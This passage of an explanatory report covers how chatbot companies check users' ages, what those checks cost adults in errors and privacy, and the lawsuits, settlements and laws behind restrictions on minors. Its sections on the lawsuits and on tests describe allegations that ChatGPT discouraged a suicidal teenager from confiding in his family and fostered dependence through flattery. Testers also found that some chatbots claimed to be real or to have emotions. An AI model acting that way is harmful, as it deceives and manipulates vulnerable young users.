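Meta, Character.AI, OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have published the share of minors their software catches or the share of adults it wrongly flags, both of which this calculation needs. OpenAI says only that age prediction "is not perfect". Meta says it has placed millions of accounts with adult birth dates in teenage settings, but either an accurate system or one that wrongly flags many adults could produce that number.

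TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that adults got stuck in the teenage version after OpenAI launched age prediction in January 2026, and that many minded being misjudged more than the extra step. Such complaints show that the software makes mistakes but not how often, since adults it classifies correctly have no reason to complain.

Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals between July and December 2025 and overturned about 1,700 bans, or roughly 3% of the number of appeals, according to its transparency report. Those figures cover bans for any reason, and Anthropic announced its new measures for detecting minors only in December. A low rate of successful appeals could mean that few bans are wrong or that wrongly banned users find it hard to prove their case.

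The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) independently tested six facial age estimation algorithms for a report published in May 2024. On a common set of visa photographs, the average error had fallen to 3.1 years, from 4.3 years in 2014. Error rates were almost always higher for women than for men. Newer software probably does better, but an average error of around three years, though small enough to tell most 12-year-olds from 30-year-olds, is far too large to separate 17-year-olds from 18-year-olds.

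Australia tested age assurance products before its ban on social media accounts for under-16s took effect. The Australian Broadcasting Corporation reported in June 2025 that face scans of school students in the trial had estimated their ages to within 18 months in 85% of cases. An error of 18 months is enough for a student of 16 and a half to pass as an adult. The trial's final report, published at the end of August 2025, concluded that age assurance could be private and effective but that no single method suited every service.

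These results cover only part of how the chatbot companies check age. Meta, Character.AI and OpenAI use age prediction to flag users they suspect are minors who gave false ages, and use face checks mostly to settle appeals. Age prediction is harder for outsiders to test. NIST can run several companies' face software on the same photographs, but a comparable test of age prediction would need the behavioural records of many people whose true ages the tester knew.

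### How the four companies use these methods

| Company | First checks | What happens to a suspected minor | How a wrongly flagged adult can respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Declared birth date, then age prediction | Meta applies its teenage settings | Selfie or identity document, through Yoti |
| Character.AI | Declared age and age prediction | The user loses open-ended chat | Selfie, then an identity document if that fails, through Persona |
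| OpenAI | Declared age and age prediction | The account moves to ChatGPT for Teens | Selfie or identity document, through Persona |
| Anthropic | Confirmation of being 18, then signs that the user is younger | Anthropic disables the account | Age check or appeal form |

Meta applies the teenage settings as soon as its software flags an account as a suspected teenager's, and the user can appeal afterwards. On Instagram, users appeal by sending a selfie or an identity document to Yoti, an age-checking company, according to Particle News' *Instagram expands AI age checks to auto-move suspected teens into Teen Accounts*. Meta also requires one of these checks when someone it suspects of lying tries to change a birth date from under 18 to over 18. If Meta suspects that a user is under 13, it deactivates the account and eventually deletes it unless the person proves their age.

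Meta introduced its prediction system gradually, starting with Instagram in the United States, Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. In May 2026 it announced the system for Instagram in the European Union and Brazil and for Facebook in the United States, and planned to add Facebook in the United Kingdom and the EU in June. Meta expanded the system on Instagram worldwide on 9 November and plans to begin similar checks on Threads later in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Expands Instagram AI Age Estimation to Teens Worldwide*.

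The pause on AI characters was supposed to cover suspected teenagers worldwide. But when Meta announced it, the company's system for moving accounts with adult birth dates into teenage settings worked only on Instagram in four countries. Unless Meta had another way to identify suspected teenagers, a 15-year-old in Brazil who had given an adult birth date could probably have kept using the characters for months.

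Meta also promised in its August settlement with state attorneys general to better detect children under 13 and teenagers who give an adult birth date, according to the company's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026). The new age checks could take up to a year to arrive, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Here’s what is changing for teens on Instagram and Facebook* (2026).

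Character.AI built its own age prediction model, which draws partly on the characters a user picks. This is probably a useful signal on a service with a huge catalogue, but adults also like characters from school dramas and cartoons. The model also uses login information, activity on the platform and data from other companies, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). Adults whom the model recognises as adults don't have to do anything. Someone it flags as a possible minor can take a selfie, and Persona asks for an identity document only if the selfie check fails.

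These checks had not reached everyone on the day the ban took effect. PiunikaWeb's *Character AI age verification rollout currently restricted to US* (2025) cites users in Brazil, New Zealand and Canada who said they had seen none, and reports that the checks were being introduced gradually within the United States. Outside the United States, the ban therefore seems to have relied at first mainly on the ages users had declared.

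In July 2026, Italy's data protection authority fined Character Technologies €158,000 for inadequate age checks and other failings, such as delays in meeting EU privacy requirements, according to OECD's *Italian Privacy Authority Fines Character.AI for Data Protection and Child Safety Failures* (2026). The authority acknowledged that the company had made improvements but ordered it to prevent blocked minors from registering again, according to Punto Informatico's *Character.AI non protegge i minori, una multa dal Garante*. Without such a measure, a 15-year-old who loses access after entering a true birth date can try again with a false one. The authority also required minors' profiles to be private by default and gave the company 120 days to respond.

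OpenAI gives users the teenage version of ChatGPT when it is unsure of their age. Its predictions can change, so an adult who has used the ordinary version for a year may get an email saying that their account has moved to the teenage one. They can keep using that version or prove their age through Persona. If they prove their age, OpenAI stops predicting it.

At the launch, OpenAI promised that wrongly classified adults would "always have a fast, simple way" to confirm their age. But according to its current help page, adults can verify their age at any time if a new prediction has moved them out of the adult version, while for others the option depends on the account. A fault in the mobile app also shows the option to some people who cannot use it.

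OpenAI has a financial reason to avoid classifying too many users as minors. It shows no advertisements in ChatGPT for Teens, so it may lose revenue when an adult stays there by mistake. This could lead the company to make appeals easy, which would help adults, or to choose a threshold that misses more teenagers. Outsiders would need to see the error rates to tell which.

OpenAI makes an exception to its usual approach in Italy, where some users must verify their age to keep their accounts. Persona may ask them for both a selfie and an identity document. According to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?*, the company deactivates the accounts of users who miss the deadline, but these users can restore access through a check run by the payments company Stripe.

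Anthropic has no teenage version to offer users whose age is in doubt. It asks new users to confirm that they are at least 18 and looks for signs that existing users are younger. In December 2025 it announced that it would flag suspected minors and deactivate their accounts, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5*. A privacy policy published in June 2026 allows it to request an age check from existing users who show signs of being minors. According to SQ Magazine, the check is done through Yoti, which either estimates age from a selfie or scans a passport or driving licence. Anthropic also uses Persona to verify some users' identity with a document and a live selfie.

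Anthropic's help page, *Identity verification on Claude*, says users can retry a failed identity check several times, for example in better light, and then contact the company. A separate form lets people appeal a ban, including one for being under 18.

*Help with age verification* (Seamus, 2026), a post on a forum for blind and low-vision users of Apple products, describes a Claude account that Anthropic had paused because it suspected the owner was a child. The face check failed every time, and Seamus expected to lose the account, with all its chats and memory, when the verification link expired after 28 days. One post is not enough to establish how common this problem is, but people who cannot see the screen probably find it harder to position their face for a camera, and those who cannot pass the check before a deadline could permanently lose their accounts.

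Misclassifying an adult as a minor therefore has much worse consequences for that adult at Anthropic than at OpenAI. The adult can still use ChatGPT for most purposes, but loses access to Claude until an appeal succeeds. Anthropic also presumably has a smaller share of minors among its users, which, as in the worked example, would tend to raise the proportion of adults among the accounts it flags. Both points favour a stricter threshold for flagging accounts, or a pause for checking before Anthropic permanently closes any account.

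### What happens to the selfies and documents

Appeals create sensitive records. In the worked example, 45,000 adults would have to send a selfie or an identity document to an outside company to correct a mistake about their age. Teenagers who accept the restrictions don't have to submit anything, so the loss of privacy falls mostly on adults.

Collecting identity documents to check age can put users' privacy at risk. In October 2025 Discord, a chat platform popular with gamers, said that an attacker had broken into a customer service contractor's systems and might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents. Users had submitted the documents to appeal Discord's decisions about their age.

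Discord has since tightened its rules for contractors. According to its *Age Assurance Update FAQ*, any partner that offers facial age estimation must now run it entirely on the user's device, and Discord receives only a signal of whether the user is an adult. This is a real improvement because the companies never receive the selfie and so cannot leak it. Users who verify their age with documents must still send them to a contractor, though Discord says the documents are deleted.

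The chatbot companies rely more on quick deletion. Persona deletes the documents and selfies of OpenAI's users within seven days, and it kept the documents of Character.AI's users for a week. Neither OpenAI nor Character.AI receives the documents. Short retention limits how much an attacker can steal at any one time, but it doesn't protect someone whose passport is still stored when a breach happens. Users also have no practical way to check that their documents are deleted.

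Persona's clients include OpenAI, Anthropic, Reddit and LinkedIn, so a failure at Persona could affect people on many services. Gizmodo reports that earlier in 2026 researchers found Persona had been checking users' biometric data against government watchlists, and that Discord then dropped its plan to work with the company. Anthropic says its contract allows Persona to use the data only to provide and support verification and to improve fraud prevention. Improving fraud prevention goes beyond checking whether someone is 18.

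### Whether app stores should check age instead

Meta wants Apple and Google to do much of the age checking. It supports laws that would require app stores to verify users' ages, get a parent's approval before a teenager downloads an app, and pass age information to the app's developer. Meta argues that one central check would protect privacy better than separate checks by every app, and would apply the same standard across the many apps teenagers use. It says that 88% of American parents support this approach.

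The argument for age checks by app stores is especially strong for companion chatbots. A new companion app has little behavioural data for predicting users' ages, and its developer may lack the money or the will to build a good system. An age signal from the store would give small developers something more reliable than a declared birth date. Users would also show a document once instead of to each app, so there would be fewer copies to steal.

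A voluntary version already exists in Australia, where parents can have Apple confirm a teenager's age range and pass it to developers when the teenager downloads an app. According to EconoTimes, Meta has started using this information but argues that optional sharing leaves protections inconsistent. That argument is reasonable, though Meta's own parental supervision tools have the same weakness.

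Apple and Google have objected to making app stores responsible for checking age. Apple argued in a February 2025 paper that verifying age for the whole store would require everyone to hand over sensitive information when only a limited set of apps needs it. Google objected the following month that, under proposals backed by Meta, developers of all kinds would learn that a user was a child, even if they had no use for the information. A law could meet part of Google's objection by limiting that information to apps that restrict minors. Apple's objection is harder to meet, because even a store that checks age only when someone downloads a restricted app has to check every adult who wants that app.

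New laws in some American states require app stores to verify users' ages and share them with developers. Anthropic blocks anyone whom the store identifies as under 18 from the Claude mobile app. If the store is wrong, Anthropic cannot correct the record and tells the user to contact the store's support team, according to Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction*. Because the store shares ages with many developers, a single mistake can lock an adult out of many apps at once.

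All three companies have an interest in the outcome, because store-level checks would move much of the cost of age assurance, and probably some of the blame for failures, from Meta to Apple and Google. Meta also lobbies on other child safety laws. Tech Transparency Project's *Inside Meta’s Global Playbook for Fighting Child Safety Laws* (2026) describes how Meta courted Australian parent influencers, who then repeated its arguments against blanket social media bans to their followers. Apple and Google have just as much reason to want apps to check ages, so the companies' motives do little to settle who is right.

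Age checks by app stores would still leave a large gap, because teenagers can use many chatbots without downloading anything. A 15-year-old blocked from downloading a chatbot's app can open its website on a school laptop. Parents can also hand down a phone that is still signed in to an adult's store account. Even if every app store verified ages perfectly, Meta, OpenAI and the others would still need age prediction for many of their users.

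## The lawsuits, investigations and laws behind the restrictions

Character.AI and Meta were both already defending lawsuits and answering regulators' questions when they restricted minors' use of their chatbots, and legislators had proposed rules that would have gone at least as far. Both decisions were voluntary only in the narrow sense that no court had ordered Character.AI to end open-ended chat for minors when it announced its ban in October 2025, and no statute required Meta to suspend teenagers' access to AI characters three months later. Whether the companies would have acted without that pressure depends on what each faced at the time and whether anyone had demanded the specific measure it chose.

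### The families' suits

Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character Technologies in federal court in October 2024, eight months after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that he had become emotionally dependent on a Character.AI chatbot inspired by *Game of Thrones*. She also sued Google, which had agreed to a $2.7 billion licensing deal with Character.AI in 2024 and rehired its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, according to Dawn (2026).

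Garcia's lawyers argued that the app was a defective product. Under this theory, a chatbot company is liable for an unsafe design much as a carmaker is for faulty brakes, even when the harm comes through words. Garcia also claimed that the company was negligent, failed to warn parents and misled the public.

Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects a chatbot's replies as speech, along with users' right to receive them. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She accepted that the company could invoke its users' free speech rights, but she was not ready to hold, at that early stage, that text generated by a language model is speech. She allowed the product liability claims where they concerned the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, rather than the ideas expressed in the chats.

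The ruling settled little law, because a judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's account is true. A later court could still have found that the chatbot's replies were protected speech. But Garcia could demand internal documents and prepare for a trial, and lawyers for other families had a legal theory that had survived its first challenge in court. Character.AI announced its ban five months later.

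In January 2026 Character.AI and Google told the courts that they had agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. They did not disclose the terms. No jury decided whether the chatbot had contributed to Setzer's death, and no appeals court ruled on the free speech question. The ban had taken effect about six weeks before the companies announced the settlement, and may have made it easier to reach because it had already removed the function that the families blamed.

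Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California state court on 26 August 2025, after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide that April. They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide, discouraged him from confiding in his family and kept talking to him even though OpenAI's software had flagged hundreds of his messages. In October they also alleged that OpenAI had knowingly loosened its rules for conversations about suicide to keep people using the product. ArcaMax reports that OpenAI said it takes safety seriously and introduced parental controls.

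In its legal defence in November 2025, OpenAI denied causing the death. It argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT, since its terms required minors to have a parent's permission and forbade users to bypass its safeguards. It also said ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had been at risk before he began using it.

The referrals are evidence for both sides. They show that the chatbot did not ignore what he wrote, but also that it detected something badly wrong 100 times and still carried on with the conversation. The argument from the terms of use may work better in court than as a defence of OpenAI's conduct, because the company offered ChatGPT to teenagers from the age of 13 and gave parents no controls to supervise them until a month after the Raines sued.

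The Raine case does not appear to have reached a verdict or settlement by early December 2026, and similar cases have multiplied. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reported that Tech Justice Law, which helped to bring the Raine case, had filed a dozen complaints against OpenAI in California's courts before adding four more on 14 October 2026. California has combined many of these cases into one coordinated proceeding, which saves the courts from hearing the same arguments repeatedly but can make individual families wait longer.

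### Inquiries, and Kentucky's suit

On 11 September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions. The orders went to Alphabet (Google's parent company), Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC asked how the companies design and approve characters, test for harm before and after release, enforce their own age limits, and make money from engagement.

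The FTC used its power to study an industry, which does not require it to suspect anyone of breaking the law, and it does not appear to have published any findings. An order of this kind still puts pressure on a company, because a company that must describe its safeguards for children to a regulator has good reason to improve them first. The FTC can also use what it learns to open a case later.

State attorneys general, who enforce consumer protection law in their states, had started earlier. In December 2024 the Texas Attorney General, Ken Paxton, announced investigations of Character.AI, Instagram and other services under two state laws on minors' data and parental controls. He said both laws cover minors' use of AI products. A year later, dozens of attorneys general wrote to 13 chatbot companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character Technologies, and asked them to commit to a list of safeguards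 by 16 January 2026.

Kentucky was the first state to sue a companion chatbot company. Its attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character Technologies on 8 January 2026, a day after news of the families' settlements. He accused the company of marketing a dangerous product to children and violating the state's consumer protection and privacy laws in the years before the ban.

Kentucky's case may also continue despite Character.AI's bankruptcy. A bankruptcy filing automatically halts most private lawsuits against a company, but US law makes an exception for governments enforcing laws that protect the public. Kentucky can still seek an order about the company's conduct, but to collect any money it has to join the other creditors in the bankruptcy court.

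### New Mexico's verdict against Meta

New Mexico took Meta to trial in February 2026. In March a Santa Fe jury found that Meta had violated the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times and ordered it to pay $375 million (Gioino, 2026, *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*). That is $5,000 per violation, the maximum under the state's law. In August a judge ruled that Meta had also created a public nuisance and added $567 million, bringing the total to about $942 million.

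The verdict probably has little to do with AI characters. New Mexico sued in 2023, mainly over adults who used Facebook and Instagram to exploit children, and the messages about chatbots and Mark Zuckerberg emerged only as the trial approached. The penalties are for what the jury found Meta had done with its social media apps.

The later court orders matter more for Meta's chatbots. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told Gioino that the state had won "a direct ban on romantic and sexualized AI chatbot interactions with minors". If his description is right, the restriction is closer to a redesign than to a ban on the product, because Meta could comply and still offer a 15-year-old a chatbot character, such as a football coach or a cheerful drummer, to talk to every night.

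Meta's pause went further than that and came months before the verdict. It also applied worldwide, while a New Mexico court can protect only teenagers in that state. Meta did not fully accept court supervision. Gioino reports that in April it threatened to withdraw its apps from New Mexico rather than comply with an order Torrez's office had won.

### Whether Meta's settlement covers AI characters

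On 26 August 2026 Meta settled with almost all the other states, shortly after their trial against it began in Oakland, California. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the settlement the same day. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. The states had accused it of designing Facebook and Instagram to keep children hooked, misleading the public about the risks and collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. In June the judge had refused to dismiss these claims before trial, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026).

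Meta's summary of the terms contains no rule about AI characters or Meta AI. Torrez complained that the deal lacks the rule on romantic chatbots, one of the protections he had hoped it would include. Teenagers in the participating states will have a two-hour daily limit across Facebook and Instagram that only a parent can lift, a block on most functions between midnight and 6 a.m., and muted notifications during school hours. Meta must also hide the number of likes and offer a feed that its recommendation software has not personalised.

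Under the agreement, Meta's time limits become stricter if Snap, TikTok and YouTube adopt equivalent ones, and a new rival could be added to that group if enough American teenagers use it (PPC Land, 2026). The definition of a new rival excludes products whose main function is an AI chatbot, so ChatGPT would not count even if it overtook Instagram among teenagers.

The time limits may not restrict conversations with Meta's own chatbots, because messaging does not count towards the two hours and stays available during the night block. Meta says this exception lets teenagers stay in touch with friends and family, but they also chat with Meta AI inside its messaging services. If the agreement treats those chats as messaging, a 14-year-old who can no longer watch videos at two in the morning could still talk to the assistant. The same exception could apply to the AI characters if Meta restored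 them.

The settlement does affect the pause indirectly, through age assurance. Within a year Meta must assess the age of every user in the participating states, and the agreement limits how many teenagers it may mistake for adults:

| Method of age assurance | Ages 13–15 | Ages 16–17 |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial, within one year | 3% | 10% |
| Meta's own, within one year | 7% | 14% |
| Meta's own, within two years | 5% | 10% |

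An accredited outside tester must check the methods every year, and if Meta hasn't assessed a user's age within 14 days of the user opening an account, it must treat that user as a teenager. While the pause lasts, any teenager Meta identifies this way should also lose access to the AI characters. The limits PPC Land reports apply only to missed teenagers, so Meta could meet all of them by wrongly restricting many adults.

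The settlement also lets the states keep claims connected to investigations that Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, listed in a letter of 25 August. The letter is not attached to the agreement, so it is unclear whether the list includes chatbots. *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement* (Whitford and Miller, 2026) reports that Weiser said on the day of the settlement that chatbots "pose a comparable concern" to social media. It would be surprising if he had given up the right to pursue claims about them the day before.

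### Why the reported sums differ

News reports put the cost of the settlement at either $17.1 billion or about $18 billion. The figures differ mainly because Texas reached its own agreement with Meta on the same day. According to JURIST, the principal agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three US territories. Texas brings the total to 52 governments. According to Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment site, New Mexico had already won its own case, and Florida's attorney general refused to join because he did not think the deal was tough enough.

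The detailed payments come from the exhibits that PPC Land added up:

| Part of the settlement | Amount |
|---|---|
| Guaranteed payments to the 51 governments over ten years | $11.66 billion |
| Payments that depend on what Meta's rivals do | $5.02 billion |
| Separate claims about Facebook users' data | $0.46 billion |
| The states' legal and investigation costs | $0.075 billion |
| Most that Meta could pay under the main agreement | $17.21 billion |
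| Texas's separate settlement | Over $1 billion |
| Both agreements together | Roughly $18 billion |

Without the legal costs, the main agreement comes to $17.14 billion, which is presumably the "up to $17.1 billion" in the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Bipartisan Settlement with Meta* (2026). The American Enterprise Institute's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) also reaches about $18 billion by counting both agreements. Meta divides its $18 billion into $12.7 billion that it will definitely pay and $5.3 billion that it may not. Both parts are slightly larger than in the exhibits, probably because Meta included Texas.

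Meta will therefore pay at least $12.19 billion under the main agreement. The larger figures depend on its competitors accepting similar limits and payments. None of this money is a penalty for AI characters, but other companies could see from the settlement how much they might have to pay if dozens of states sued them over harm to children. The states soon turned their attention to OpenAI.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

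Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* calls the case the first of its kind by a state. Eight more states filed suits on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. These suits are in eight different state courts but share lawyers and long passages of text, according to Bernard and Hendrix.

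The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They cite cases in which ChatGPT allegedly encouraged or failed to discourage suicide and violence, gave dangerous medical advice or reinforced users' delusions. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. The day before, a mother had made a similar complaint in a proposed class action, a suit on behalf of many people with the same grievance.

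Their argument about companionship closely follows the states' earlier argument against Meta. According to the states, ChatGPT flatters users and imitates human emotion because this keeps people talking and makes them dependent. If a court agreed, a friendly manner could become a legal risk even in a conversation with no sexual or dangerous content. So far these are allegations, and OpenAI can point to rules against ChatGPT claiming feelings or encouraging dependence. Those rules may not help OpenAI much if the states can show that ChatGPT often breaks them.

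Texas sued OpenAI and Altman nine days later. Paxton accuses them of deceptive trade practices and of violating the SCOPE Act, a state law that protects children online. Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT Safety and Minors' Access* (2026) quotes his allegation that ChatGPT "falsely represents itself as having human emotions and characteristics" to win users' trust. He wants the court to ban ChatGPT for minors in Texas, impose penalties of $10,000 per violation and require independent safety reviews, according to WBAP's *Paxton Sues OpenAI And Sam Altman Over Suicide Claims, Seeks ChatGPT Ban* (2026).

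Banning minors from ChatGPT would go much further than Character.AI's ban, because they would also lose help with schoolwork. It would limit ChatGPT to adults, roughly as Anthropic already limits its app, but by court order and only in one state.

Paxton sued OpenAI eleven days before an election in which he was running for the US Senate. Klibanoff (2026) pointed out in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* that Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI, was funding Paxton's campaign. That is a fair reason to be wary of the timing and of so sweeping a demand, but not to dismiss the claims, because nine other states had already made similar ones, and Arizona's attorney general is a Democrat.

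All these states except Florida sued OpenAI after it had launched ChatGPT for Teens, so the redesign did not prevent the lawsuits. Redesigns may also carry a legal risk that bans do not. A company that keeps a chatbot open to teenagers has to tell parents why it is safe, and if an advertised alert arrives three days late, a state can argue that the advertisement was deceptive. Character.AI promises less when it says that minors have no open-ended chat, and that promise is easier to keep. A cautious lawyer therefore has a reason to prefer closing a product, whether or not that is better for teenagers.

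### What the laws require

The laws in force ask much less of companies than the attorneys general do. The main measures that deal with companion chatbots or apply to them are:

| Measure | Who is covered | What it requires for minors | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | A reminder every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human; steps to prevent sexual content | In force since 1 January 2026 |
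| New York, companion law | Operators of AI companions | Nothing specific to minors; all users get reminders that the companion is not human, and crisis referrals | In force since 5 November 2025 |
| United States, GUARD Act | Providers of AI companions and other chatbots | A ban on AI companions for minors, with age verification for every user | Bill introduced 28 October 2025; does not appear to have become law |
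| Australia, online safety codes | Companion chatbots and other services | Age assurance before access to sexual and other harmful content | In force for chatbots since 9 March 2026 |
| European Union, AI Act | Providers of AI systems | No minimum age; a ban on exploiting the vulnerabilities of age in ways that cause significant harm | Ban in force since February 2025 |

California's law defines a companion chatbot as a system that responds in a humanlike way and can meet a user's social needs over many conversations. It exempts customer service bots and video game characters that talk only about the game. The definition may well cover ChatGPT, regardless of how OpenAI labels it. Every operator must publish a plan for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

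The law's duties towards minors apply only if the operator knows that a user is a minor. This is a weakness, because a company that never checks for minors has fewer duties than one that does. Character.AI's and OpenAI's age prediction software therefore increases the number of users to whom these duties apply. The reminder requirement is also modest, since the law's interval between reminders is twice as long as OpenAI's for ChatGPT.

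California's legislature also passed a much stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have prohibited companion chatbots for minors if they were foreseeably capable of harms such as encouraging self-harm or sexual conversation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 13 October 2025, the day he signed SB 243, and said it could unintentionally lead to a total ban on minors' use of such tools. His concern was reasonable, since no company can show that a language model is incapable of a harmful reply. Sixteen days later, Character.AI adopted a similar ban on its own service.

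The campaign for a stricter law continued after the veto. Common Sense Media proposed a ballot measure on children and AI, OpenAI proposed a rival one, and in January 2026 the two agreed to promote a single text. It called for age assurance, parental controls and limits on emotional dependence, most of which OpenAI had already announced. A company in that position has little to change if such a law passes, and it benefits if competitors have to bear the same compliance costs.

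New York's law took effect before California's but sets the same rules for minors and adults. Operators must tell users at the start of a conversation and every three hours afterward that they are not talking to a human. They must also refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

The GUARD Act, by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, is the only measure in the table that would require a ban. Companies could not verify users' ages just by asking for a birth date. The bill would also make it a crime to offer minors a chatbot that solicits sexual conduct, with fines of up to $100,000. It defines an AI companion partly by whether its design encourages simulated friendship or emotional interaction, so the distinction between companions and general assistants would become a legal one. OpenAI's rule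 that ChatGPT should not call itself a friend might then help keep the product open to teenagers.

Outside the United States, Australia has the most direct rules. Its codes explicitly cover companion chatbots, and the regulator can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million. However, the codes address harmful content and would still allow a 15-year-old to have friendly conversations with a chatbot every night. In November 2025, the European Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions and social media, but its resolution is not legally binding. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules that would restrict emotional companionship itself, by requiring a guardian's consent before a minor could use a chatbot for it.

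No American or European law in force required Character.AI's ban or Meta's pause, but the companies may have acted partly to influence future legislation. The case for prohibiting AI companions for minors is weaker if the best-known services have already withdrawn them, and a company that acts before a law passes can choose its own restrictions.

### What the timing can and cannot prove

The companies' main announcements all came close to some legal event:

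| Announcement | What the company faced at the time |
|---|---|
| OpenAI promises parental controls, 2 September 2025 | The Raines had sued a week earlier |
| Meta promises parents controls over AI characters, 17 October 2025 | The FTC had sent its order five weeks earlier, and California had enacted SB 243 four days earlier |
| Character.AI announces its ban, 29 October 2025 | Garcia's and other families' suits and the FTC's inquiry were pending; senators had introduced the GUARD Act the day before |
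| OpenAI adds principles for under-18s, 18 December 2025 | The Raine case was pending; SB 243 would take effect in two weeks |
| Meta announces its pause, 23 January 2026 | Trials in New Mexico and Los Angeles were about to begin; the attorneys general's deadline had passed a week earlier |
| Meta announces alerts for parents, July 2026 | The states' trial was due in August, after Meta had failed to have the case dismissed |
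| OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, 18 August 2026 | Florida had sued in June |

The timing is weaker evidence than it seems that legal pressure caused the restrictions. Between September 2025 and August 2026 there was a new lawsuit, hearing, inquiry or law almost every month, so a company that picked its dates at random would usually have landed near one. Character.AI can hardly have planned a four-week withdrawal, a replacement product and a new age check overnight in response to the GUARD Act, although it could have known that the bill was coming.

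The Raines' suit against OpenAI asked for parental controls and age verification, among other things, and OpenAI promised the controls seven days later. Because the promise matched a demand in the suit, it is better evidence of the suit's influence than the timing alone. But OpenAI released working controls within a month of the promise, which suggests that it had begun building them before the suit. The suit probably affected when OpenAI announced the controls, and perhaps how quickly it finished them, more than whether it built them.

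Meta's pause matches the legal demands less closely. Nobody in these cases is known to have asked Meta to suspend all AI characters for teenagers worldwide, and the later settlement did not require it. The timing is consistent both with fear of the trials and with Meta's explanation that it did not want to build the same controls twice.

Legal pressure also doesn't explain why the companies chose such different measures. The FTC sent its order to seven companies on the same day. Character.AI responded to the general pressure with a ban and Meta eventually with a pause, while OpenAI, Google and Snap kept open-ended chat available to teenagers. Differences between their businesses probably explain more. Fewer than a tenth of Character.AI's users said they were minors, and Meta could withdraw its characters and still offer teenagers an assistant. A similar restriction at OpenAI would have shut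 teenagers out of its main product.

A company can restrict its product because of a lawsuit without admitting the claims in it, and still sincerely deny them. US federal courts generally do not let plaintiffs use a later safety improvement to prove that the earlier product was defective, because that could discourage companies from making such improvements.

Internal records from the weeks before each decision would be much better evidence than dates, and some may still emerge in the cases against OpenAI. Meta settled with the states in August 2026 but does not appear to have restored teenagers' access to its AI characters by early December. That is weak evidence against the idea that the pause was only a way to get through the trials. Although the settlement eased the pressure on Meta, private individuals and school districts could still continue their own suits, and Torrez was already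 drafting a bill on chatbots in New Mexico.

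## What studies and product tests show about harm and benefit

Most of these lawsuits and laws assume that companion chatbots can harm teenagers. Research gives that assumption some support, but each method has limits. Adults posing as teenagers can show that a chatbot gives dangerous replies, but not how many real teenagers receive them. Surveys can show that teenagers who confide in chatbots are lonelier than others, but not whether the chatbots made them lonely. Experiments that randomly assign people to use a chatbot or do something else can show what effect the chatbot has, but researchers have run them almost entirely with adults.

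### Tests by adults posing as teenagers

Common Sense Media has run the best-known tests. Its testers play teenagers who range from curious to vulnerable to provocative, using accounts registered to minors with the protections for that age turned on when possible. The group often repeats a test because a language model can answer the same message differently each time. Torney (2025) told the US Senate in *Testimony of Robbie Torney* that the group works with Brainstorm, a mental health lab at Stanford Medicine.

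Common Sense Media (2025) released its assessment of Meta AI on 28 August 2025. Testers with teenage accounts talked to both the assistant and the AI characters on Instagram, Facebook, WhatsApp and the Meta AI app. They counted a failure when a chatbot helped plan something dangerous, ignored an explicit disclosure of self-harm, claimed to be a real person or turned away a reasonable request for support. One character told a tester, "Oh yeah I saw you in the hallway." On another account, the memory feature saved remarks about hunger and weight but not the tester's love for her sister or her liking for history class. The group rated Meta AI "unacceptable" and advised that nobody under 18 use it.

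The full assessment, Common Sense Media's *Meta AI*, also reports some good replies. The chatbot could be supportive about sexual orientation and gender identity, and it sometimes offered crisis resources. Its filters caught sexual content much better than before Meta's earlier fixes, though not every time. However, the assessment says that safety systems "regularly fail" without giving a failure rate or the number of accounts or conversations, so readers cannot tell how often the failures occurred.

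Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* gave the same rating to companion apps, including Character.AI. Chatbots on these apps routinely claimed to be real and to have emotions, despite disclaimers. In the group's separate assessment of Character.AI, some testers found that switching to voice mode removed the protections the app had added for teenagers. The group saw promise in story writing and in conversations about peer pressure, but no tester had an entirely beneficial experience.

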